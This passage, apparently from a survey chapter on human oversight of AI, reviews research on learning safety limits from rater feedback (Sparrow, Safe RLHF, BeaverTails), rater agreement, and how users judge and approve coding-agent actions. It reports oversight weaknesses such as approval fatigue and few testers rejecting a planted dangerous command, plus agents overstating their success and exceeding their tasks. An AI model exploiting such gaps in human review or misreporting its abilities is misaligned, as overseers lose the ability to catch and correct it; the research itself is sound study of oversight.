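The standard model led to costs 20 to 35 per cent above the limit. The method in the third column kept costs very low, but its robots achieved little. In the button task they earned an average reward of −2.0, compared with 8.7 for robots trained with the dead zone. The dead zone also reduced reward somewhat, most clearly in the pushing task, from 4.1 to 3.2. In two simulated highway tasks with a limit of 0.1, the dead zone kept costs at 0.07 and 0.08, while the standard model exceeded the limit in both.

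A simpler remedy would be to train the standard model with a stricter limit. When Li and colleagues tried this in the goal task, it reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. They add that engineers who have only an overseer's labels don't know the numerical limit, so they can't lower it by a chosen amount. Their own method has a similar difficulty. They compared the estimates with the simulator's true costs to establish that a δ of 1 worked best and that 2 made the robots too cautious, and someone with only human answers couldn't make that comparison.

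The method also assumes that the overseer never makes mistakes, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. They define a run as safe if its true cost is within the limit and treat every label as correct, so their results on these tasks show how the method performs with a flawless judge. People would sometimes contradict themselves, and some would have the wrong limit in mind.

A dead zone would not correct a wrong limit, because it moves the runs that the overseer calls unsafe further from the limit but leaves the limit where the overseer set it.

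### Preferences with reasons

An ordinary comparison doesn't show why the overseer prefers one run to another. The overseer may prefer one car's run because it drove slightly faster, or because the other car hit somebody. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask overseers for their reasons and give preferences about safety more weight.

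Engineers first train a world model, a simulator that a network learns from recordings of earlier drives. The recordings have to include some failures, but the engineers can stage these safely, for example by letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers. A user then drives in the simulator for a few minutes and causes some accidents on purpose, so the engineers get examples of danger without waiting for the agent to produce them.

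Next, the user watches pairs of short clips from these drives. The user says whether each clip is safe, then says which is better only if both are safe. The computer turns the answers into a target probability that the first clip is better. With the researchers' example weights, the target is 1 if only the first clip is safe and 0.75 if both are safe but the user prefers the first. It is 0.5 if both are unsafe or the user has no preference.

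In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. The model can therefore learn from the reason that an unsafe clip is much worse than a slow one, which it would not learn from a plain preference.

With this version, though, touching the grass counts as being just as bad as crashing into another car. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore also developed a version for several dangers. The user picks the more serious reason for preferring a clip, such as avoiding another car, a pothole or the grass, and the engineers give each reason its own weight.

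They tested the method with real users on a car-racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars. Within the learned simulator, preferences led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Adding reasons could make the driving significantly safer, or reduce the danger the user cared about most, though sometimes performance or other kinds of safety got worse.

The researchers also offer a proof that rewards learned this way put safety first. It shows that safety answers have a stronger effect on the reward model while the model is still unsure. At a predicted probability of 0.5, a target of 1 has twice the effect of a target of 0.75. This makes safer behaviour more likely but doesn't make safety a hard limit. Safety is still part of the reward, so a large enough gain in speed could outweigh it, just as the fixed penalty failed to stop the simulated car at the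 blockade.

A mistaken answer about safety also has more influence than a mistaken preference. Suppose a user wrongly thinks that driving over the grass is dangerous. The method then ranks every harmless clip with grass in it below a clip without grass, using the strongest possible training target. If a user instead wrongly thinks that the grass is safe, they next choose the better clip, and may well pick one where the car cut across the grass to save time. That choice would encourage the agent to do it again.

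The user can also be right about what the clip shows but wrong about the real car. If the learned simulator makes the tyres grip too well, a corner taken too fast will look safe, and the user's answers and the agent's plans will share the error.

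## Raters who judge rules and preferences for chatbots

A chatbot that only writes text has no physical abilities to misjudge, so the people who train it mostly judge what it may say. These overseers, whom engineers call raters, read conversations and either pick the reply they like best or decide whether the chatbot broke a rule.

DeepMind's Sparrow, from 2022, was the first large chatbot to learn from raters' judgments about both rules and preferences. Google had already collected ratings for individual rules for LaMDA, but did not use the separate ratings to reduce or measure rule-breaking.

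### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave the chatbot Sparrow 23 rules. Some forbid threats, insults or financial advice, and others require the chatbot to stay on topic and not repeat itself. Each rule is short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others.

A few of the rules depend on what Sparrow can do. It must not claim to have a body or to take actions in the real world, because it can only converse. A rater who didn't know this might accept "I've sent the email" as a helpful reply. If engineers later gave the chatbot an email account, the same sentence could be true, and old labels marking it as a violation would be wrong. Labels for a clumsy robot go out of date in the same way when it learns to steer. The rule against threats doesn't have this problem, because threats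 are unacceptable whatever the chatbot can do.

To collect violation labels, the researchers showed a rater one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it. Afterward, the same rater rated whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from definitely broken to definitely followed. The researchers reduced these answers to yes or no and threw out the "unsure" ones. They gathered 14,576 conversations this way. In a separate task, raters saw an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. This produced about 50,000 comparisons, to which the researchers added 23,000 from an earlier system.

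Naming a rule makes raters look for problems they would otherwise overlook. In a test with 1,078 conversations, half the raters tried to get the chatbot to break one particular rule about harm, while the other half tried to make it say anything harmful, with the rules listed as examples. Raters given one rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it, most noticeably the rule against financial advice, which few people think of as harm. But raters with the open-ended instruction also found harms that none of the rules covered, in at least 19 conversations, about 3 per cent of the total. Engineers who use only particular rules would never collect labels for those harms.

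### Combining the two answers

Glaese and colleagues trained a preference model on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters could also mark every reply as bad. In those cases, the researchers trained the model as if an imaginary reply with a score of zero had beaten all the real ones, which gives the scores a rough zero point. A separate rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a rule, given the conversation and the rule's text.

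Sparrow writes eight candidate replies, half of them based on web searches, and shows the user the one with the highest score:

score = σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i.

This formula is surprisingly lenient towards a reply that will probably break one rule. Suppose one reply has an average preference score and a 99 per cent chance of keeping each of the 23 rules. Its score is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. Another reply has the same chance of keeping 22 of the rules but only a 10 per cent chance of keeping the last. Because the formula takes the 23rd root of the product of these chances, the rule score only falls to 0.90. If raters like this reply better by one point on the preference scale, it scores 0.73 × 0.90, or about 0.66, and Sparrow shows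 it. An advantage of just over 0.2 points would have been enough. Without the root, the first reply would have scored 0.40 and the second 0.06.

The reward during reinforcement learning also allows this exchange. It is the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, after the researchers put both on a common scale, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. The raters answered a question about what Sparrow may say, but their answers became part of a reward instead of a constraint. A reply that raters like enough can make up for a broken rule, just as driving at the blockade was worth the fixed penalty for the simulated car.

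### Which training made Sparrow break fewer rules

Training on preferences alone made the chatbot much more popular with raters than the original model, which was guided only by a written prompt, but the chatbot also broke rules more often. Glaese and colleagues found that adding the rule model to the reward and including hostile conversations in the training each reduced rule-breaking. Using both reduced it most, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting chatbot to the original model.

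The researchers then compared the prompted model with one that imitated good replies and one that learned by reinforcement. Imitation and reinforcement learning both reduced rule-breaking. Choosing the best of eight replies made all three models more popular. The final Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with choosing from eight, which did best on both measures. It broke the rule in 8 per cent of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. When it cited evidence, raters found 78 per cent of its answers plausible and supported by that evidence. The figures were 76 per cent for the imitating model and 71 per cent for the prompted one when they also chose from eight replies.

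Preferences may have encouraged rule-breaking because many of the raters who compared replies had never done the rule task. They could pick a reply that broke a rule without knowing the rule existed. For instance, a rater may well prefer a confident medical answer to advice to see a doctor.

Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, subtle bias, insults, and medical and legal advice, where Sparrow remained vulnerable. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they collected too little data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material, and that web searches often turned up pages that supported a forbidden answer. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because they had 1,168 ratings for the medical rule but only 1,013 for financial advice and 517 for threats, which are not among the rules that failed to improve.

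Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many of them, which a rater who judges one answer at a time can't see. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy from 87 to 65 per cent on questions about social groups where the right answer was "I don't know", and its mistakes tended to follow stereotypes.

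### A cost model with a zero point

Dai and colleagues at Peking University developed Safe RLHF in 2023, a method in which raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. Raters first label each reply as safe or unsafe. A reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Raters then compare replies to the same request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. To give a single ranking, each rater would have to decide how much each quality counts, and different raters might weigh them differently.

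The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The cost model C learns from both the harmlessness comparisons and the labels. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful reply and y₂ the less harmful one, its loss is

L = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a reply that the rater labelled unsafe and −1 for a safe one. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

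The first term is small if the more harmful reply has the higher cost. The other two are small if unsafe replies have costs above zero and safe ones have costs below it. Suppose y₁ is unsafe with a cost of 2, and y₂ is safe with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, so the loss is 0.49. If we add 5 to both costs, the first term doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between them. But the safe reply now has a cost of 4, which raises its term to 4.02 and the total loss to 4.07. The safety labels therefore keep the boundary between safe and unsafe replies at zero, which comparisons alone can't do.

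Dai and colleagues would have liked to require a cost of zero or less for every reply, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0.

The weight on cost adjusts during training to enforce this limit. The safety margin, d, was 0 in the first of three rounds and 3 in the other two, when the average cost had to be −3 or lower. A reply with a cost of exactly −3 has a 95 per cent chance of being labelled "safe". The limit applies only to the average, so some replies can still have costs above zero.

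The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful replies to 53.08 per cent of the test requests. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45 per cent. The final model's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness also improved. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would pick its reply over Alpaca's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. However, the researchers' own crowdworkers judged which replies were harmful, so the fall to 2.45 per cent shows that the chatbot learned what these raters considered safe. The raters would probably overlook the same dangers in the test that they overlooked in training.

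Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low or high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than the adjustable weight did.

### What comparisons add to labels

If yes-or-no labels are enough to set a limit, engineers might save money by leaving out the harmlessness comparisons. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this with a dataset from the same project. They trained several versions of Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 compare each version's replies with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4 picked the trained version.

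| Trained on | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons and safety labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and 14 harm classifiers, using the highest probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Helpfulness comparisons and 14 harm classifiers, using the average probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One combined comparison | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Each classifier estimates the probability that a reply is harmful in one category. Averaging these probabilities resembles Sparrow's rule score and has the same weakness: a reply with a probability of 1 in one category and 0 in the other 13 averages only 0.07. Taking the highest probability avoids this, but a bad reply and a terrible one still get nearly the same score if both have probabilities near 1. The cost model learns which is worse from the comparisons.

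The last row is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the training method, using a plain reward without an adjustable limit. A single comparison that mixed helpfulness and harm led to more harmless but less helpful replies than the classifiers did, and it did much worse than separate comparisons on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the gap between the first and last rows may come from the training method rather than the question raters answered.

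### How often raters agree

Separating the questions may also make raters' answers more consistent. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53 per cent of safety comparisons, compared with 61.65 per cent when a single comparison had to cover both.

These percentages understate the differences in agreement, because two people who answered by flipping coins would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for chance agreement with measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which are 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

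*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a comparison from outside chatbot safety, studies an agent that looks for information its user needs but hasn't asked for. If a customer wants different boots, for example, the agent has to find the account before it can find the order. Two people judged whether each of the agent's possible questions pursued such an unstated need, and which of two questions was better to ask.

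| Study | What raters judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | Did the chatbot break any particular harm rule? | – | 0.53 |
| Glaese and colleagues | Did it say anything harmful? | – | 0.37 |
| Glaese and colleagues | Which of three replies is best? | 67% | 0.44 |
| Dai and colleagues | Which reply is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Dai and colleagues | Which reply is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
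| Dai and colleagues | Which reply is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Ji and colleagues | Is the reply safe? | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Ji and colleagues | Which reply is more helpful? | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Ji and colleagues | Which reply is more harmless? | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Levy and colleagues | Does the question pursue an unstated need? | 88% | 0.76 |
| Levy and colleagues | Which question is better? | 68% | 0.24 |

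Dai et al. and Ji et al. report only percentages. The last column is based on an assumed chance agreement of 50 per cent for their comparisons and 51 per cent for the safety label, because 55 per cent of the safety labels were "unsafe".

In all three studies that asked both kinds of question, raters agreed more on a specific yes-or-no question than on which option was better. However, a yes-or-no format alone doesn't ensure higher agreement. Sparrow's raters agreed less on whether a conversation contained anything harmful than other raters did on which of three replies was best. They agreed more on the same conversations when they went through particular rules. The difference between the two harm results is fairly reliable because both come from the same 1,078 conversations, but the comparisons of replies used other conversations.

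The case for splitting one comparison into two is weaker. Dai and colleagues found a clear benefit, but raters making the separate comparisons in BeaverTails agreed no more than Dai and colleagues' raters did on a combined one. Part of the harmlessness ranking in BeaverTails was also fixed by the safety labels, since raters saw them and had to place safe replies above unsafe ones. The raters must have agreed less on pairs where both replies had the same label than on the ranking as a whole.

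Levy and colleagues' result fits the general pattern well, but it comes from two people. Another pair might have had more similar tastes, or disagreed about what counts as an unstated need.

### Two months of disagreement

Ji and colleagues found it hard to get consistent labels. In the first two weeks, raters judged safety and ranked the replies in a single step. The researchers checked a sample of each batch and rejected every batch because too many of the labels differed from their own. Raters and researchers repeatedly disagreed about whether a false answer counts as harmful and about how a chatbot should handle topics such as gun control.

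The researchers then split the task so that raters first decided whether each reply posed a risk in each of the 14 categories, and only then ranked the replies. Over two months, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent. Ji and colleagues credit much of this to breaking their standards into yes-or-no questions, which they say raised agreement by about 15 per cent.

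Other things changed during those months too. The labelling company asked for urgent meetings with the researchers, and in April and May the two teams discussed raters' questions almost daily. The raters also had time to practise and could learn from rejected batches which answers the researchers wanted. A group that kept the old single-step task but had the same meetings might also have improved. There was no such group, so the effect of the new questions is uncertain.

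The company also had a financial reason to get its raters to agree with the researchers, who accepted a batch only if at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers matched their own. The researchers had kept 70 of about 200 candidates after a test that also required 90 per cent agreement with their answers, so people who saw harm differently were unlikely to be selected.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

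High agreement is reassuring if raters make their mistakes independently. If each rater judges 90 per cent of the replies correctly, with errors scattered at random, two raters will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. This is almost exactly the rate of agreement on safety labels in BeaverTails. But raters who all follow the same mistaken instruction would agree at least as often.

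The instructions for BeaverTails show how this can happen. In one example, someone asks what happened on January 6th, and the chatbot describes a presidential election in Ukraine. Raters are supposed to label this answer safe, because under the guide false statements count as harmful only if they concern ethics, law or personal safety. That may be a sensible rule, and raters who follow it will agree, but their agreement shows only that they understood the guide, not that the rule is right.

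Agreement also depends on the replies being judged. Ji and colleagues compared verdicts from people, GPT-4 and their own classifier on replies from four chatbots. The verdicts differed more often for the two chatbots that gave more unsafe replies than for the other two, whose replies were nearly all safe. An engineer who measures agreement on easy conversations will overestimate it for difficult ones.

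Sometimes people agree because nobody has noticed the problem. Glaese and colleagues reproduce their discussion of a conversation in which a user asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend. Sparrow replied that the user wanted someone male and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the conversation was good. Then another researcher noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it has no gender. If the discussion had ended one message earlier, the researchers would have recorded their agreement without noticing this problem.

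Levy and colleagues knew which of two questions led the agent to more of the evidence it needed, so they could check their two raters' preferences against a measured result. The raters picked the more useful question 65 and 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They could recognise a question about an unstated need fairly reliably, but were much less able to tell which question would be more useful.

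Harm has no such independent result, so researchers have to choose a standard. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues show in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) that this choice affects which raters appear to judge well. They used a dataset in which members of the public scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), while trained raters followed written guidelines to label the same images as safe or unsafe.

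The researchers measured two abilities: telling harmful images from harmless ones, and giving higher scores to images that are more likely to be harmful. Someone can have the first ability without the second. Suppose the share of images that break the guidelines is 20 per cent at each of a rater's scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 90 per cent at 4. A score of 4 from this rater is a useful warning, but an image scored 3 is no more likely to be harmful than one scored 1.

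Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters came last at ordering images by severity when judged against the guidelines, though they were about as good as other groups at telling harmful images from harmless ones. Groups of Black raters came last at both tasks when judged against the scores of everyone else in the crowd, but at neither when judged against the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised people that the crowd as a whole judges differently.

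Removing the raters who disagree most with the majority would therefore have excluded people whose judgements were closer to the guidelines than some other raters' were. A single cut-off is also risky, because a score of 3 can indicate a likely violation when it comes from one group and hardly anything when it comes from another. These ratings are of images, and a second dataset in the study covers online comments, so the differences between groups may not hold for chatbots' replies.

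### Safety without safety labels

Lin and Brown (2026) argue in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that engineers can recover a shared sense of safety from raters' ordinary comparisons, even though nobody labels anything as unsafe or explains a choice. The raters want different things but avoid the same dangers.

Lin and Brown assume that each rater's reward for a step has a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is a penalty of K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If a run has ten steps and the personal part of each is between −1 and 1, the personal parts add up to between −10 and 10. If K is more than 20, even an unsafe run with a personal value of 10 is worth less than −10, the least a safe run can be worth. Every rater therefore prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model will learn to do the same, given unlimited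 comparisons.

That model still has no threshold, and it also learns rater preferences that are unrelated to safety. In one test, a simulated body had to run without entering forbidden areas. Raters who wanted a target speed of 0 supplied ten times as much data as those who wanted a speed of 5. The learned reward ranked safe runs above unsafe ones, as the proof implies, but it also overrated slow runs. If a new task had required speed, the majority's preference for slow runs would have hindered the agent for reasons unrelated to safety. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies enough of the data, the model ranks all runs exactly as that group does. With ten possible runs, any share above 90 per cent is enough.

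The system learns skills instead of a single reward. It first learns a range of behaviours that different raters like, then trains a controller to combine them for a new task, using only that task's reward. Since every rater avoided danger, the skills and most combinations of them should be safe. In simulated control tasks and a small language task, this greatly reduced safety violations compared with pursuing the task reward alone. The agents did about as well at their tasks as agents trained with the true safety signal, and unequal amounts of data from different raters affected them less.

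Asking overseers what an agent can safely do depends on raters agreeing about what is unsafe and caring about it more than anything else they want. This is plausible for a robot that might hit a wall but doubtful for chatbots, because training on preferences alone made Sparrow break more rules. Either its raters didn't recognise the violations or they liked the replies enough not to mind. Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest that people do not share one scale of harm.

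The BeaverTails experiment is more favourable to Lin and Brown. The model that learned from one combined comparison was more harmless than the original in 68.64 per cent of cases, so mixed preferences carry information about safety. But the researchers had told the raters to take harm into account, and ordinary users who pick the reply they like best have no such instruction. The method also would not correct a mistake that all raters share. If they all think a robot fits through a gap that is too narrow for it, the robot will learn from their preferences to drive into the gap.

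In control tasks, methods that learn limits from comparisons have usually asked raters about safety separately, as the method with a "dead zone" did. This needs more labels, but raters don't have to put safety above everything else in each choice.

### Models that apply the rules

Developers have since handed much of this work to language models. People still write the rules, but they no longer label most of the replies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, a model compares replies against written principles, and its choices replace people's comparisons for harmlessness. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI used rule-based reward models, in which a language model classifies a reply according to written instructions. With deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, the chatbot itself learns the text of the safety rules and reasons about them before it answers.

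A model can check a reply against far more rules than a person can. Glaese and colleagues asked each rater to apply at most five rules to a conversation, because people can't keep many in mind. They expected their rule model to need changes before it could handle hundreds.

Automatic judges can have systematic errors of their own. Ji and colleagues tested two moderation tools of the time on replies to hostile requests. Google's Perspective API reacted strongly to particular words, so it flagged proper refusals if the conversation contained sexual language. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged one of ten replies from GPT-3.5 about sexual content and two of ten from another chatbot, although people, GPT-4 and the researchers' own classifier had judged every one safe. Training on such errors would teach a chatbot to avoid the topic even when it could answer harmlessly.

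## Users who predict what a language model can do and approve its actions

Once a language model can run commands, edit files and spend money, its users have to judge what it can do and decide which actions to allow. People misjudge what robots can do even when they can see a robot's wheels and the step it has to climb. A language model has no body, so users have to rely on its earlier answers, what they have heard about it, and how hard a task would be for a person.

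### Guessing from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects including law, literature and arithmetic.

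For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is sensible, because a correct answer about a television comedy reveals little about arithmetic. When people did generalise, they were sometimes wrong. For example, they became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after it answered an economics question correctly, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

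Such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the first model, used only for arithmetic, makes no mistakes.

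To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's confidence b in each answer. A correct answer scored b, and a wrong one scored α(1 − b), where α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. Someone with these priorities should use the model when their confidence is at least

α/(1 + α).

This is the break-even rule for the dog's jump, with a loss α times the gain. The table shows three of the eight models.

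| Model | Score at 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence.

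However, the reversal is small. At the 99 per cent threshold, almost all of the score comes from wrong answers, so a score of 0.379 means people's average confidence in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong was about 62 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 pairs of questions, and the confidence figures came from a program trained to predict people's revisions. A real user would also see many answers before trusting a model with anything important.

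All eight models are long obsolete, so their scores say nothing about current ones. The way people generalise may have changed less.

### Tasks that are hard for people

People also expect a model to struggle with whatever people find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, does so on 414 school mathematics problems. It measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The model answered 82 per cent of the problems correctly, against 67 per cent for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

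Participants earned money for accurate predictions. For each extra point of difficulty, their estimates of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for another person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They thought ChatGPT was about 16 points less likely to solve a problem that 60 per cent of people fail than one that 10 per cent fail, although difficulty did not affect its performance.

In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly assigned problems either to people or to an AI and saw whether the answer was right. People solved 78 per cent of easy problems and 23 per cent of hard ones, while the AI solved 66 per cent of both. After 60 rounds, 34 per cent of participants chose the AI for both easy and hard problems when it had a name and typed out its answers like a person, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a "black box". The AI's success rate was the same in both versions. Small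 talk similarly raised people's ratings of a robot without making it more capable.

The mistake made fairly little difference in this case. Using the AI for everything gives 66 per cent correct answers, and the best division of work gives 72 per cent. The mistake would matter more if the AI were worse at the easy problems or if failures on them did serious harm.

How difficult people find a task can also be a good guide to how well a model will do it. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on questions that people had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Whether it is a mistake to judge a model by what people find difficult therefore depends on the task and the model.

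Engineers also cannot rely on asking the model what it can do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks predicted success on 77 per cent. The form of the question also affected the agents' estimates, which were most realistic when the researchers asked them to look for bugs in the work.

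### What people pay after seeing mistakes

People may state one belief about a model and act on another. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Under the rules, the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. A participant who cared only about average earnings, and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had before, should therefore have bid 50 cents times its success rate.

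| Failures seen | Bid that matches the record | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

Bids fell as failures increased, but by only 6 cents where the record implied a drop of 20. They were also low throughout, especially for the best tool. Participants may have misjudged it, but they may also have bid low because they disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their own skill at writing the instructions, which they had to do themselves.

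Dreyfuss and Raux's account predicts that failures on simple diagrams will put people off most. Bids averaged 23 cents after such failures and 25 cents after failures on complex diagrams, which was not a significant difference. But failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI significantly more. An engineer who collected only ratings would have found an effect that barely appeared in the bids, where money was at stake.

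Anthis and colleagues' participants bid as if they underrated the tool, but a team at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. People judged answers better when the wording expressed uncertainty. As with reaching and jumping, the direction of the error is hard to predict for a new task.

Using a model doesn't necessarily correct a user's first impression of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people completed three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. A page showed them a model's name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, but sometimes a stronger or weaker model answered instead. People's evaluations reflected the expectations the page had created more than the model's performance. An overseer who has worked with an agent for an hour may therefore still report what its label led them to expect.

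### Approving nearly everything

Users of coding agents make a great many permission judgements. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users who review its work manually see a permission prompt, where they approve or reject an action before it happens.

Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic published the August figures to promote an automated check that replaces most of the prompts, although it had earlier conceded that the check was arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

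A user's approval rate doesn't measure how often they make mistakes, because most prompts concern harmless actions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous actions, and two users each approve 97 per cent of the prompts. One rejects all 10 dangerous actions, plus 20 harmless ones that seem unnecessary. The other rejects 30 prompts at random and will usually catch none of the dangerous actions.

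An experiment shows how much the approval rate depends on the mix of actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved about 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the others.

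Their overall approval rate was therefore about 73 per cent. If only 1 action in 100 had gone beyond the task, the same people, exercising the same care, would have approved about 94 per cent of actions, which is much closer to Claude Code's rate.

The 97 per cent rate also leaves out the users who review least, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode without approval prompts. It excludes many routine approvals too, because users can tell Claude Code not to ask again about certain commands. These two omissions shift the rate in opposite directions.

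### Reading the prompts

Surveys give a better idea of how much attention users pay to the prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt.

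Skimming approval prompts can be reasonable if people read the important ones closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so for unexpected requests. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

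But even a user who reads a prompt carefully can't usefully judge whether to allow an action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

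Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as accessing the internet or reading passwords and other secrets. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups.

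Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents weren't more careful either. Among them, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't heard of such problems. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The researchers asked about habits and not about what happened afterwards, so the survey doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes.

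### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure mistakes directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it.

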